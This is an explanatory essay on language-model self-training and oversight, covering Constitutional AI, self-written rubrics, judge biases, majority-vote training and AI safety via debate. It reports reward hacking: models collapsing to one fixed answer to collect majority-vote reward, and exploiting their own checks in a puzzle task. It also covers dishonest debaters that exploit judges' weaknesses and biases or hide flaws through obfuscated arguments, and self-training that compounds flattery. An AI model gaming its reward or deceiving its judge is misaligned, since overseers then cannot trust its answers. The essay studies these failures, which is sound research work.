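In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of principles written by people. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 to make a model less harmful without collecting human labels for harm. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and developers use its verdicts to train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

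This preference model is separate from the policy and stays fixed, unlike the judge in a self-rewarding model. *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2025) calls the method a hybrid because human comparisons still provide the training data on helpfulness.

Written principles let outsiders see and criticise the standard a model uses to judge answers. They can also reverse the model's preferences. A model that readily helps with harmful requests may still recognise that its answer was harmful when a principle directs its attention to harm. The principle determines the direction of change, but applying it depends on the model's understanding.

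The model's own preferences still affect its verdicts wherever the principles leave room for interpretation. Suppose one principle favours the more honest reply and another the kinder one. Honesty favours telling the novelist that the book is not ready. Kindness might favour praise, or it might favour the same honest reply, which could spare the novelist a year of rejections. If the model already leans towards comfort, it may read "kinder" as "more comforting", and its verdicts will then train the preference model to do the same.

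### Rubrics that the model writes

A fixed list of principles is too general to grade answers to every kind of question. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) have the model write a new rubric for each question. Their method, POP, starts with a document, such as a medical article. The model writes a question based on the document, then answers it up to 32 times without seeing the document. It writes up to five weighted criteria, such as accuracy or clarity, with the document in view again, and grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion.

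DPO trains the model on the answers with the highest and lowest weighted averages. Huang and colleagues ran one round with two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B. The base version's score on HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by human experts, rose from 26.7 to 29.6. The version already trained to follow instructions rose only from 40.4 to 41.1, though its creative writing score rose from 59.8 to 62.6.

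The model graded itself generously. On the same answers and rubrics, it gave an average of 1.23 out of 2, while GPT-4o-mini gave 0.95. Its full rankings were also poor, but it was much better at telling its best answer from its worst:

| Standard for comparison | Rank correlation (1 is perfect) | Best answer ranked at least as high as the worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's own rubrics and grades | 0.34 | 85% |
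| Human experts' rubrics, graded by GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 79% |

A weak judge can still provide useful training because POP uses only the two extremes. The document gives the judge information that the answers lacked, but removing it lowered agreement with GPT-4o-mini on the extremes only from 85% to 82%.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that uses a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, and tests it on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The judge writes rubrics from Wikipedia articles, which the answering model has to find for itself. Experiments with judges of different sizes showed that writing the rubrics was harder than grading. A smaller model could grade with little loss, but when it wrote the rubrics, the average benchmark score fell by 2.8 points. Its criteria often left out specific facts, so any answer on the topic could meet them.

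The rubric is even harder to write for questions about values. The model can take the right date or dose from an article, but no document specifies how much the novelist's feelings should count against a frank assessment. The model can decide that only by using preferences it already has.

### How a judge's biases compound

Model judges have several known biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, a 2026 paper, lists preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers and a certain emotional tone. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders reduces the effect of position. Preferences for longer answers and for the judge's own writing are harder to remove.

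Length bias compounds because a self-judge compares each answer only with others from the same round. If it favours longer answers, the winner will tend to be longer than average, however long the average already is. The next model then writes longer answers, and the judge again favours the longer ones. In the self-rewarding experiment, average length grew by 42% in one round and 64% in the next.

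Kwan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with and without a penalty for length. For two rounds, both versions improved about equally. In the third, the version without the penalty fell to an average score of 32.8 on eight benchmarks, below its starting score of 37.7, while the version with it reached 43.1. The model trained without the penalty had learned to shorten its private reasoning to make room for longer answers.

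Simple rules can limit the growth of a judge's bias towards long answers. Meta-rewarding chooses the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the winner, and POP discards pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words. These rules work because researchers knew about length bias and could count words. A judge's bias towards flattery could grow in the same way, but flattery is harder to measure than length.

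Self-preference is also common. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that work with both images and text and reported self-preference in all of them, though relatively little in GPT-4o.

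Some self-preference is deserved. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may correctly prefer its own answers every time if its opponent is much weaker. The medical study largely avoids mistaking this for bias because it compares how different judges rank the same answer. Rubrics don't eliminate the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in judges that graded against set criteria, and it was stronger when a judge recognised an answer as its own.

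In a self-rewarding loop, one model writes and judges all the answers, so a bias that favours them all equally cancels out. That bias would matter if developers added a human answer to the comparison, because the judge would tend to mark down the one answer that could correct it. A judge might also favour whichever of its own answers is most typical of it. Researchers have proposed that models prefer their own answers partly because they are familiar, although in the rubric study familiarity did not explain all of the bias.

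To see how a preference for typical answers would compound, suppose the judge's score for an answer is its honest estimate of quality, $q$, plus a familiarity bonus of $\alpha\log\pi_t$. Under the KL-penalised objective, with the current model as the reference, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose $\alpha/\beta$ is 0.5 and the judge rates the candid reply to the novelist $0.1\beta$ higher on quality than the flattering one. A model that starts by flattering 60% of the time flatters 85% of the time after five rounds, even though its judge rates candour higher. A model that starts at 52% falls to 33%. In this example, flattery declines if the starting rate is below about 55% and increases if it is above that.

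### Collective Agency

The methods so far mostly try to make answers more helpful or less harmful. Anantaprayoon and colleagues, who work mainly at the company Integral AI, wanted a broader value that would still apply to systems far more capable than today's. They call it *Collective Agency* and define it as the "infinite expansion of agency across spacetime". It has four aspects:

- knowledge, the growth of perception and understanding
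- benevolence, the commitment to empower others
- power, the capacity to carry out intentions
- vitality, the ability to renew, grow and endure

The researchers treat these four as inseparable, so a good answer should advance them together. They argue that this balance discourages deception and lets different value systems coexist.

For the Dynamic Alignment training method, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and checked 1,000 prompts about everyday plans and decisions. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b then wrote eight answers to each prompt under an instruction to maximise Collective Agency. The same model gave each answer a single score, from 0 for misinformation, coercion or harm to 5 for a "transformative, holistic advance" of all four aspects of Collective Agency with no downsides.

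Training used group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the rest less likely. If seven answers score 4 and one scores 5, the 5 gets an advantage of about 2.6, so a single generous score can have a large effect. During this update, the researchers removed the instruction about Collective Agency so that the model would learn to pursue it unprompted.

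On 100 new prompts, GPT-4.1 judged which answer better reflected Collective Agency. Excluding prompts where its choice changed when the answers were shown in the opposite order, it preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's 87.2% of the time. General abilities hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 72.4% on a test of following instructions and from 37.0% to 36.6% on difficult science questions, and stayed at 34.4% on competition mathematics.

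The result shows that a model can train itself towards an abstract value without losing its other skills, at least as another model reads that value. GPT-4.1 took no part in the training, so it provides some outside check. But no person compared the answers:

| Step | Who or what decided |
|---|---|
| What Collective Agency means | The researchers |
| Which situations to practise on | o4-mini, using the researchers' criteria |
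| Which answers advance it | gpt-oss-20b |
| Whether the training worked | GPT-4.1 |

OpenAI made all three models, and a shared interpretation of the definition could explain the result. If both judges associate benevolence with mentions of community and feedback, the trained model will learn to mention them and GPT-4.1 will rate its answers higher. A simple preference for the writing of OpenAI models would not explain the result, since both sets of answers came from gpt-oss-20b.

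In one example, the user asks how to digitise an archive with unfamiliar software. Both answers give sensible plans and suggest a tutorial for future volunteers, but the trained model also suggests consulting the community and sharing a draft for review. GPT-4.1 praised it for these additions, which may be real improvements or just typical of answers about Collective Agency. The comparison also didn't adjust for length, although longer plans have more room to touch on all four aspects.

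Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge the risks of circular evaluation and "self-reinforced value drift", and they plan to add human feedback and negotiation between copies of the model. They have not yet tested whether the training affects honesty or harmlessness. Comparing the trained model with the original model, given the definition as an instruction, would also help show how much the training adds to a good prompt.

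Even a perfect judge of Collective Agency would need to interpret it. A candid reply to the novelist increases the friend's knowledge, while an encouraging one may do more for the friend's vitality. Under the definition, the two should rise together, but it doesn't specify which matters more when they conflict. Two models could interpret the definition in opposite ways, train themselves in opposite directions, and each give its own replies a 5.

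## Can a closed loop add anything the model did not already hold?

In a *closed loop*, all the training data and feedback come from the model itself. Self-rewarding comes close, apart from the human examples it starts with. Such a loop can't supply a fact the model has never seen, but it can still improve the model, because a model may hold knowledge that it seldom uses in its answers.

### Sharpening

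Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, called this kind of gain *sharpening*. They start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that self-training cannot create information the model lacks. But training can reduce the computation needed to use the model's "hidden knowledge".

The knowledge is hidden because judging an answer can be easier than writing one. A language model writes one word at a time. It can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer may require searching through exponentially more candidates as the answer's length grows.

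Suppose a model opens its reply to the novelist with praise 60% of the time and with criticism 40% of the time. After praise, it continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each complete flattering reply has a probability of 20%. After criticism, it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that candid reply has a probability of 36%. If the model always picks the most likely next step, it will give a flattering reply, even though its most probable complete reply is the candid one.

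Sharpening moves probability onto the answers that the model itself scores highest. The score can be the probability of the whole answer, some other measure of confidence, or a written verdict. In the simplest version, the model writes many answers to each prompt and trains on the one with the best score. After training, a single call produces an answer that scores about as well as the best of many did before. This is one round of the scheme that Christiano proposed in 2017, with repeated sampling as the amplification.

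Huang and colleagues tested the selection step with seven models on six tasks. They drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often worked better than generating an answer by always picking the most likely next word. For the small model Phi-3.5-Mini, correct solutions to math problems had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved performance.

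The method can only select answers that the model writes. If the best-scoring answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the model needs about a thousand attempts to produce it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs grows with the average of $1/\pi(y^*|x)$, where $y^*$ is the model's most probable answer to the prompt $x$.

### When the reward is the model's own probability

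Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study what happens when a model repeats this for many rounds. They use the model's own log-probability as the reward, so round $t$ looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi_t(y|x)\right] - \frac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the reference is now $\pi_t$, the reward is $\log\pi_t$ and the weight of the penalty is $1/b$, so

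$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\,e^{b\log\pi_t(y|x)} = \pi_t(y|x)^{1+b}.$$

Each round raises every probability to the power $1+b$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. (If $\beta$ stands for the weight of the penalty, as in earlier sections, the power is $1+1/\beta$.) With $b=1$, the update squares the probabilities. Suppose the model starts with three possible replies to the novelist:

| Round | Flattering | Candid | Questioning | 1 ÷ highest probability |
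|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.02 |

The order never changes, because raising two positive numbers to the same positive power leaves the larger one larger. But the gaps grow, with the odds of flattery over candour rising from 1.7 to 2.8, then 7.7, then about 60.

Fu and colleagues present their main theorem as an explanation of how self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model. The theorem limits how often training fails, and the definition of failure is important. Training fails on a prompt if the final model gives *its own most probable answer*, $y_T^*$, a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of such prompts after $T$ rounds is at most of order

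$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples per round, $c$ is the model's lowest confidence in any of its top answers, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its runner-up. The starting model enters through $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of the quantity in the table's last column. The loop overcomes a poor start in the sense that the term $B_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows.

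A "poor" start therefore means an unsure one. The bound doesn't refer to correct answers or to what people want. By this measure the loop in the table succeeds, since it ends up 98% sure of flattery, and a model that began at 98% would have had almost nothing to fix. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They expect efficient learning to follow once the model has stabilised, but the theorem's target is still the model's own favourite. The theorem guarantees consistency, which brings correctness only if the favourite was correct to begin with.

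The fixed order applies to complete answers, so the balance between *kinds* of answer can still shift. In the earlier example, the model flattered 60% of the time, in three wordings, and was candid 40% of the time, mostly in one. One round with $b=1$ raises the share of candid replies to 52%, and three rounds raise it to 97%. The share rises only because the flattery came in more wordings, not because the model's values changed. If the candour had come in three wordings and the flattery mostly in one, the same three rounds would have driven the model to flattery.

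Training on a judge's written verdicts can change a model in more ways than training on its log-probabilities can. The verdicts can disagree with the probabilities, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, so training on them can reverse the model's habits. The loop then sharpens the model towards whatever the judge prefers, with no outside evidence to correct the judge.

### Majority votes in place of an answer key

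Researchers can test closed loops on mathematics problems by hiding the correct answers during training and using them afterwards to score the model. In *majority-vote training*, the model solves each problem many times, and a solution earns a reward if its final answer matches the most common one. Another reward, *self-certainty*, is higher when the model concentrates its predictions for each next word on a few candidates.

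In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using majority votes over 32 solutions to each problem. With two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new competition problems essentially matched that of a copy trained on the true answers. Peak accuracy was about double the starting level.

On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy kept pace at first and peaked after about 400 to 600 steps. Then it collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. If a model always gives the same answer, its answers always match, so it earns the full reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

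He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with five different rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. The rewards failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made solutions too short, since every extra word lowers the product.
- Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.
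- Majority votes and self-certainty lasted longest. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, though, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

They also prove a result for majority votes that resembles the power law. With a KL weight of $\beta$, a fully optimised update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that answer keeps its majority and every update raises its share, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

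He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the most likely answer stayed the same and only its probability rose.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues tested more models on mathematics and science in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority votes gave lasting gains only to a Qwen model that had already trained on about a trillion extra words and symbols of mathematics. A general Qwen model improved at science at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

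Rahman and colleagues then trained a Llama model, from a family that had failed these tests, on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions to about 43,500 problems. After that, majority votes did improve it. They conclude that the outcome is largely settled before reinforcement learning begins. This fits sharpening well, because the loop drew on knowledge from earlier training.

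Collapse is avoidable. Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay it:

- They could stop training at the peak by checking accuracy on 1% of the DAPO problems, but this requires correct answers for those problems.
- They could take all the votes from a frozen copy of the original model, which kept training stable and worked about as well.
- They could train only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen by how strongly the model agreed with itself.

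He et al. add that training on 128 problems or fewer never collapsed, while training on 512 or more did. These remedies keep a model from abandoning the questions altogether, but they don't correct a frozen vote that is wrong.

### Why wrong votes can still push the right way

Some of these results are puzzling if a vote can only reinforce the majority answer. When He et al. trained the small Qwen model on single problems where its most confident answer was usually wrong, it began to solve two other problems it had been getting wrong. It also improved on competition tests after training on 32 problems where almost every majority vote was wrong.

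Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by pointing out that every problem in a batch helps to adjust the same parameters. In typical batches, a problem's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other problems account for the rest. A wrong vote does lasting damage only if many wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction.

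Write $R$ for the size of the sideways push that wrong votes add, relative to the push from the true answers. For a batch of $B$ problems, of which a share $\varepsilon$ have a wrong majority,

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

The push from a wrong vote has typical size $s_e$, and the push from a true answer has typical size $s_g$. The alignment $\rho_e$ is 0 if different errors push in unrelated directions and 1 if they all push the same way, and $\rho_g$ is the same measure for true answers. Unrelated pushes largely cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number, while pushes in the same direction add up in full.

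An invented example shows how much this matters. Let 30% of the votes be wrong, let all pushes be equally large, and let $\rho_g$ be 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. Then $R$ is:

| Alignment of the errors | Batch of 256 | Batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\rho_e = 0$) | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Same as the true answers ($\rho_e = 0.02$) | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Ten times as strong ($\rho_e = 0.2$) | 0.89 | 0.95 |

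The error rate is the same in every row. More data removes scattered errors and does nothing about strongly shared ones.

Measurements support this. Across five models, the average push from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the push from true answers, within the margin of error. Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the true answers. Reversing 20% of the verdicts at random did not change the direction. But when they reversed the same share by a shared rule, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the cosine between the two directions fell from about 1 to 0.29. When they reversed 31% by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so training pushed slightly away from the truth.

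Rahman and colleagues had seen a similar tolerance. When they replaced 70% of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science. A Llama model did worse once half the answers were wrong.

A closed loop can do more than reinforce the model's first answers. Wilson and colleagues looked at 66 hard problems, outside the training set, on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The model had used methods that worked on some problems to correct its answers to others.

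The gain was still mostly sharpening, as their results on a set of 500 problems show:

| Gain in accuracy after 20 steps | Trained on majority votes | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| The majority of 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Training on majority votes made a single answer from the model nearly as accurate as a majority vote over 64 answers had been before training, but it hardly improved the majority vote itself. Training on the true answers improved both.

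### Do moral errors scatter?

Majority votes work in mathematics because correct attempts agree on one answer while wrong attempts scatter across many. If a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and gives each of 14 wrong answers 5% of the time, it is usually wrong, but the correct answer still wins the vote. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern within single solutions, where correct ones tend to settle on their final answer early and incorrect ones switch between answers for longer. When a wrong answer does win the vote, errors on other problems rarely push in the same direction, so most of the damage cancels out.

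Moral opinions probably lack much of this structure, partly because there are fewer ways to be wrong. If the question is whether the novelist's friend should hear the truth now, a vote has about two options, so every mistaken answer counts towards the same one. Open-ended replies vary more, but someone has to decide which ones count as the same answer. He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable rule for that.

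Shared errors are a greater worry. A model that flatters the novelist probably also flatters the poet, the amateur singer and the founder with a bad business plan. Each error pushes the parameters towards more praise, much as the shared rule about length pushed Wilson and colleagues' model towards the wrong solutions. Training on human ratings could also spread flattery across many topics at once. Wilson and colleagues expect verified answers to have the greatest advantage over a model's own votes where many people share a misconception.

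Some moral errors are different. A model might condemn a lie in one version of a story and excuse it in another because the names or the order of events changed. These mistakes could well vary from one wording to the next, and a vote across many rewordings would remove some of them. The model would become more consistent, and it would also become better if the verdict it gives in most versions is the sounder one.

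None of these studies tested moral opinions, so how far the errors in them scatter is unknown, and it is hard to find out from inside the loop. Wilson and colleagues could measure whether errors shared a direction because they had the correct answers. For moral questions, people would have to supply the verdicts, and they would disagree about some of them.

### What a closed system needs

Schaul treats the problem more generally. He calls it *Socratic learning* when a closed system improves itself through language alone, with its outputs serving as later inputs. The name comes from Socrates, who sought knowledge by questioning people rather than by collecting observations. Schaul imagines a circle of philosophers who deliberate undisturbed for thousands of years. They might reach profound conclusions or drift into error together.

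Schaul sets three conditions for the system to keep improving. The first is feedback that keeps agreeing with the judgment of an observer outside the system as the agent changes. Majority votes met this condition early in training but not later. The second is coverage, which requires the agent to keep producing a wide enough range of behaviour. Good feedback can't make up for poor coverage. For example, a judge that prefers candour has nothing to reward if the model never writes a candid reply. The third is enough computing power and memory, which Schaul expects to become less of a limit with time.

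Schaul's main example of what a closed system could achieve is an agent that writes mathematical proofs. A proof checker verifies them, and the agent earns a point for each new proof of a listed statement. The agent also invents smaller results that help with later proofs. In the example, this growing stock of results eventually leads to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers.

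Such a system could make new discoveries without receiving any information from outside. The axioms and the rules of logic already determine which statements follow from them, but working out the consequences takes a great deal of computation. Similarly, the rules of Go already determined which moves were good before AlphaGo Zero began to play. The lack of new information therefore doesn't limit a system much when it contains something that determines the right answer. Schaul acknowledges that a proof checker avoids most of the difficulty of finding good feedback.

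Sometimes the model can do the checking itself. He et al. trained two small Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution takes only arithmetic, which is much easier than searching for one. Each model judged its own solutions. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they later recovered, and its actual success rate rose throughout. So a model can be a useful judge of its own work when judging is much easier than solving. But judging how well a reply weighs a friend's hopes against a frank assessment is not obviously easier than writing the reply.

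For subjects where answers are harder to check, Schaul proposes *language games*, each with rules for the conversation and a score at the end. He suggests using many narrow games, because a reliable score is easier to design for a narrow game than for good behaviour in general. One game might reward spotting false claims about a manuscript, and another might reward predicting how a writer will understand a review. A separate critic would decide which games are worth playing, and could wait to see what agents learn from each one. The critic would still have to judge whether an agent that had played the games was becoming kinder or only more persuasive, which is the original question about values. Schaul acknowledges that language games don't guarantee alignment, and he expects developers to keep checking.

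### The case for sharpening values

The optimistic argument starts from the premise that a model may have learned a good deal about human values that its usual replies don't reflect. Its training text includes advice, apologies, court judgments, novels, and arguments about what people owe one another. Its usual reply might flatter the novelist, but when shown that reply beside a candid one, the model might still correctly judge that most people in the friend's place would later be grateful for the candid one.

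In that case the values can come from the model itself. It only has to act on what it can already recognise, and sharpening could help with that. Yuan and colleagues' model already agreed with most human rankings before they trained it to judge, so it contained some information about human preferences. The results from mathematics also offer hope that sound judgment on many ordinary cases could correct a bad habit on a few others.

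This argument depends on the self-reward favouring the best of what the model has learned. A model learns both what people value on reflection and what pleases them at the time. Human text contains many sets of values, and a reward based on probability favours whichever is most common in the model's own answers.

Suppose a developer trained a model only on books from a period when most writers accepted slavery and a few argued against it. The model would have learned the arguments for abolition, so it would already hold the better view among others. Majority-vote training would still make it more confident that slavery was acceptable, because its errors would all favour that view and a vote counts only conclusions, not the reasons for them. If the model instead judged the arguments, it might choose differently, provided it could recognise a strong argument for a conclusion it seldom reached.

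## Why might the honest side win a debate?

Unlike a vote, a debate shows a judge the reasons for a conclusion. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this form of self-play for questions that people can't judge without help. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. This verdict determines the winner, as the final score does in Go, and the winner gains what the loser loses. Once trained, the model can answer questions without holding a debate.

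Neither copy has to defend a wrong answer, since both may give the same answer. The reward is zero-sum to stop the copies from cooperating against the judge. If both earned points for seeming honest, they could back up each other's lies.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the other copy might point out, while the honest copy needs to expose only one flaw. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea, proving that a rule for picking the winner can have a very low error if the side that ought to win usually has many more moves available. Whether the honest side has more moves in a real argument depends on the subject and the judge.

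### How a dispute narrows to one step

Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. They replace the human judge with a simple program $H$ that answers yes or no in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The range of problems it can help solve depends on what it has to judge:

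| What the judge does | Condition for "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question $q$ alone | $H(q)$ | P |
| Checks a solution $x$ that a model proposes | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| Judges a claim $x$ and one reply $y$ | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Judges a debate of many turns | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

Here $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". The second row resembles ordinary reinforcement learning from human judgements, where a person who can't solve a huge sudoku can still check a finished one. In the third row, a claim wins only if no reply can defeat it. With more turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time.

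Debates can achieve this because each turn discards most of the argument. One of the examples in the 2018 paper is counting prime numbers, which also works on a small scale. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64. Suppose one copy, the claimant, says there are 19. It must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two numbers add up to 19. At least one of them must then be false. The other copy, the critic, picks a false one, and the claimant has to split that range in turn:

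| Range in dispute | Claimed number of primes | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

The claimant now has to insist that 49 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 7. The judge has done six additions and checked one number. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so a trillion numbers would need about 40 splits. If the claimant had told the truth throughout, the critic would have had no false number to pick.

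Playing out a game of Go narrows a dispute in the same way. Two strong players who disagree about which side is winning can finish the game, and a beginner can then count the score.

The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made of simple logical steps. The claimant writes down the result of every step, and the critic names one that is wrong. For a calculation with $s$ steps, the judge has to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. With about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find out which step the critic named, and three more for that step's claimed result and two inputs. Like the PSPACE argument, this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

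The 2018 paper included one small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that recognised a digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. Two programs that saw the whole image took turns revealing six pixels between them. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had named in advance. The honest side won on 88.9% of the images. When the other program didn't have to commit to one false digit, the honest side won on 74.4%.

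Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. The liar exploited this weakness in the judge, just as the adversaries in the Go experiments exploited a weakness in KataGo.

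### How the judge sets the equilibrium

The PSPACE argument assumes that the judge always gets the last step right. If the judge makes mistakes, the result depends on the probability $w$ that an honest copy beats a dishonest one. Suppose that two honest copies or two dishonest copies each win half the time. Then, against any opponent, the probability of winning is $w - 0.5$ higher for an honest copy than for a dishonest one. The only equilibrium is therefore honesty if $w$ is above 0.5 and dishonesty if it is below.

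The exponential update from the preference game shows how fast training would move. Suppose a model starts out honest in half its debates, and the step size $\eta$ is 5:

| Honest side's win rate | Honest debates at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 45% | 50% | 22% | 8% | 0.7% |

If a bias in the judge lowers the honest side's win rate from 60% to 45%, the same training that taught honesty teaches dishonesty.

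Judges' biases could plausibly be large enough to matter. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI-written debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side repeated an early claim to anchor the reader, used a logical fallacy, used jargon or argued at extra length. These techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. A shift of that size in favour of liars would cut the honest side's win rate from 55% to about 46%.

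No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The researchers also kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But they told the models which techniques to use, while self-play would search for whatever works best on the judge.

Judges chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so differences between the stories may explain part of this gap. Irving and colleagues had suggested holding each debate in both orders, which would cancel an advantage from speaking first but not one from rhetoric.

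A debate can also be too short for the honest side to win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debaters who can only reveal true facts to a judge who reasons perfectly. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the honest answer wins, because either side can reveal everything. With fewer turns, the honest answer is no longer guaranteed to win. Suppose the answer depends on whether an even number of ten facts are true, and each fact is as unpredictable as a coin toss. After seeing nine of the facts, the judge still has only a 50% chance of getting the answer right, the same as after seeing none.

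Even if honesty is the equilibrium, training may not stay there. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both copies become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer need to, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. Training against a pool of earlier versions might prevent this, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guaranteed it.

### When neither side can find the flaw

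A more basic problem, now called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, appears when the debaters have limited computing power. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. A dishonest copy splits a false claim into parts so that one part must be wrong, but neither copy can work out which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how an honest critic can lose, using the example of a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long, which is the difficulty that RSA encryption relies on. The claimant says that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The critic knows this is false, but to win it must pick a range that contains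 a factor, and it can't tell which ones do.

In this case lying is easy and refuting the lie is practically impossible, so the central claim of the 2018 proposal fails. The PSPACE argument avoids the problem because a critic with unlimited computing power would find the factor. Self-play doesn't help, because a critic that is a copy of the claimant can't find flaws that are too hard for the claimant to find.

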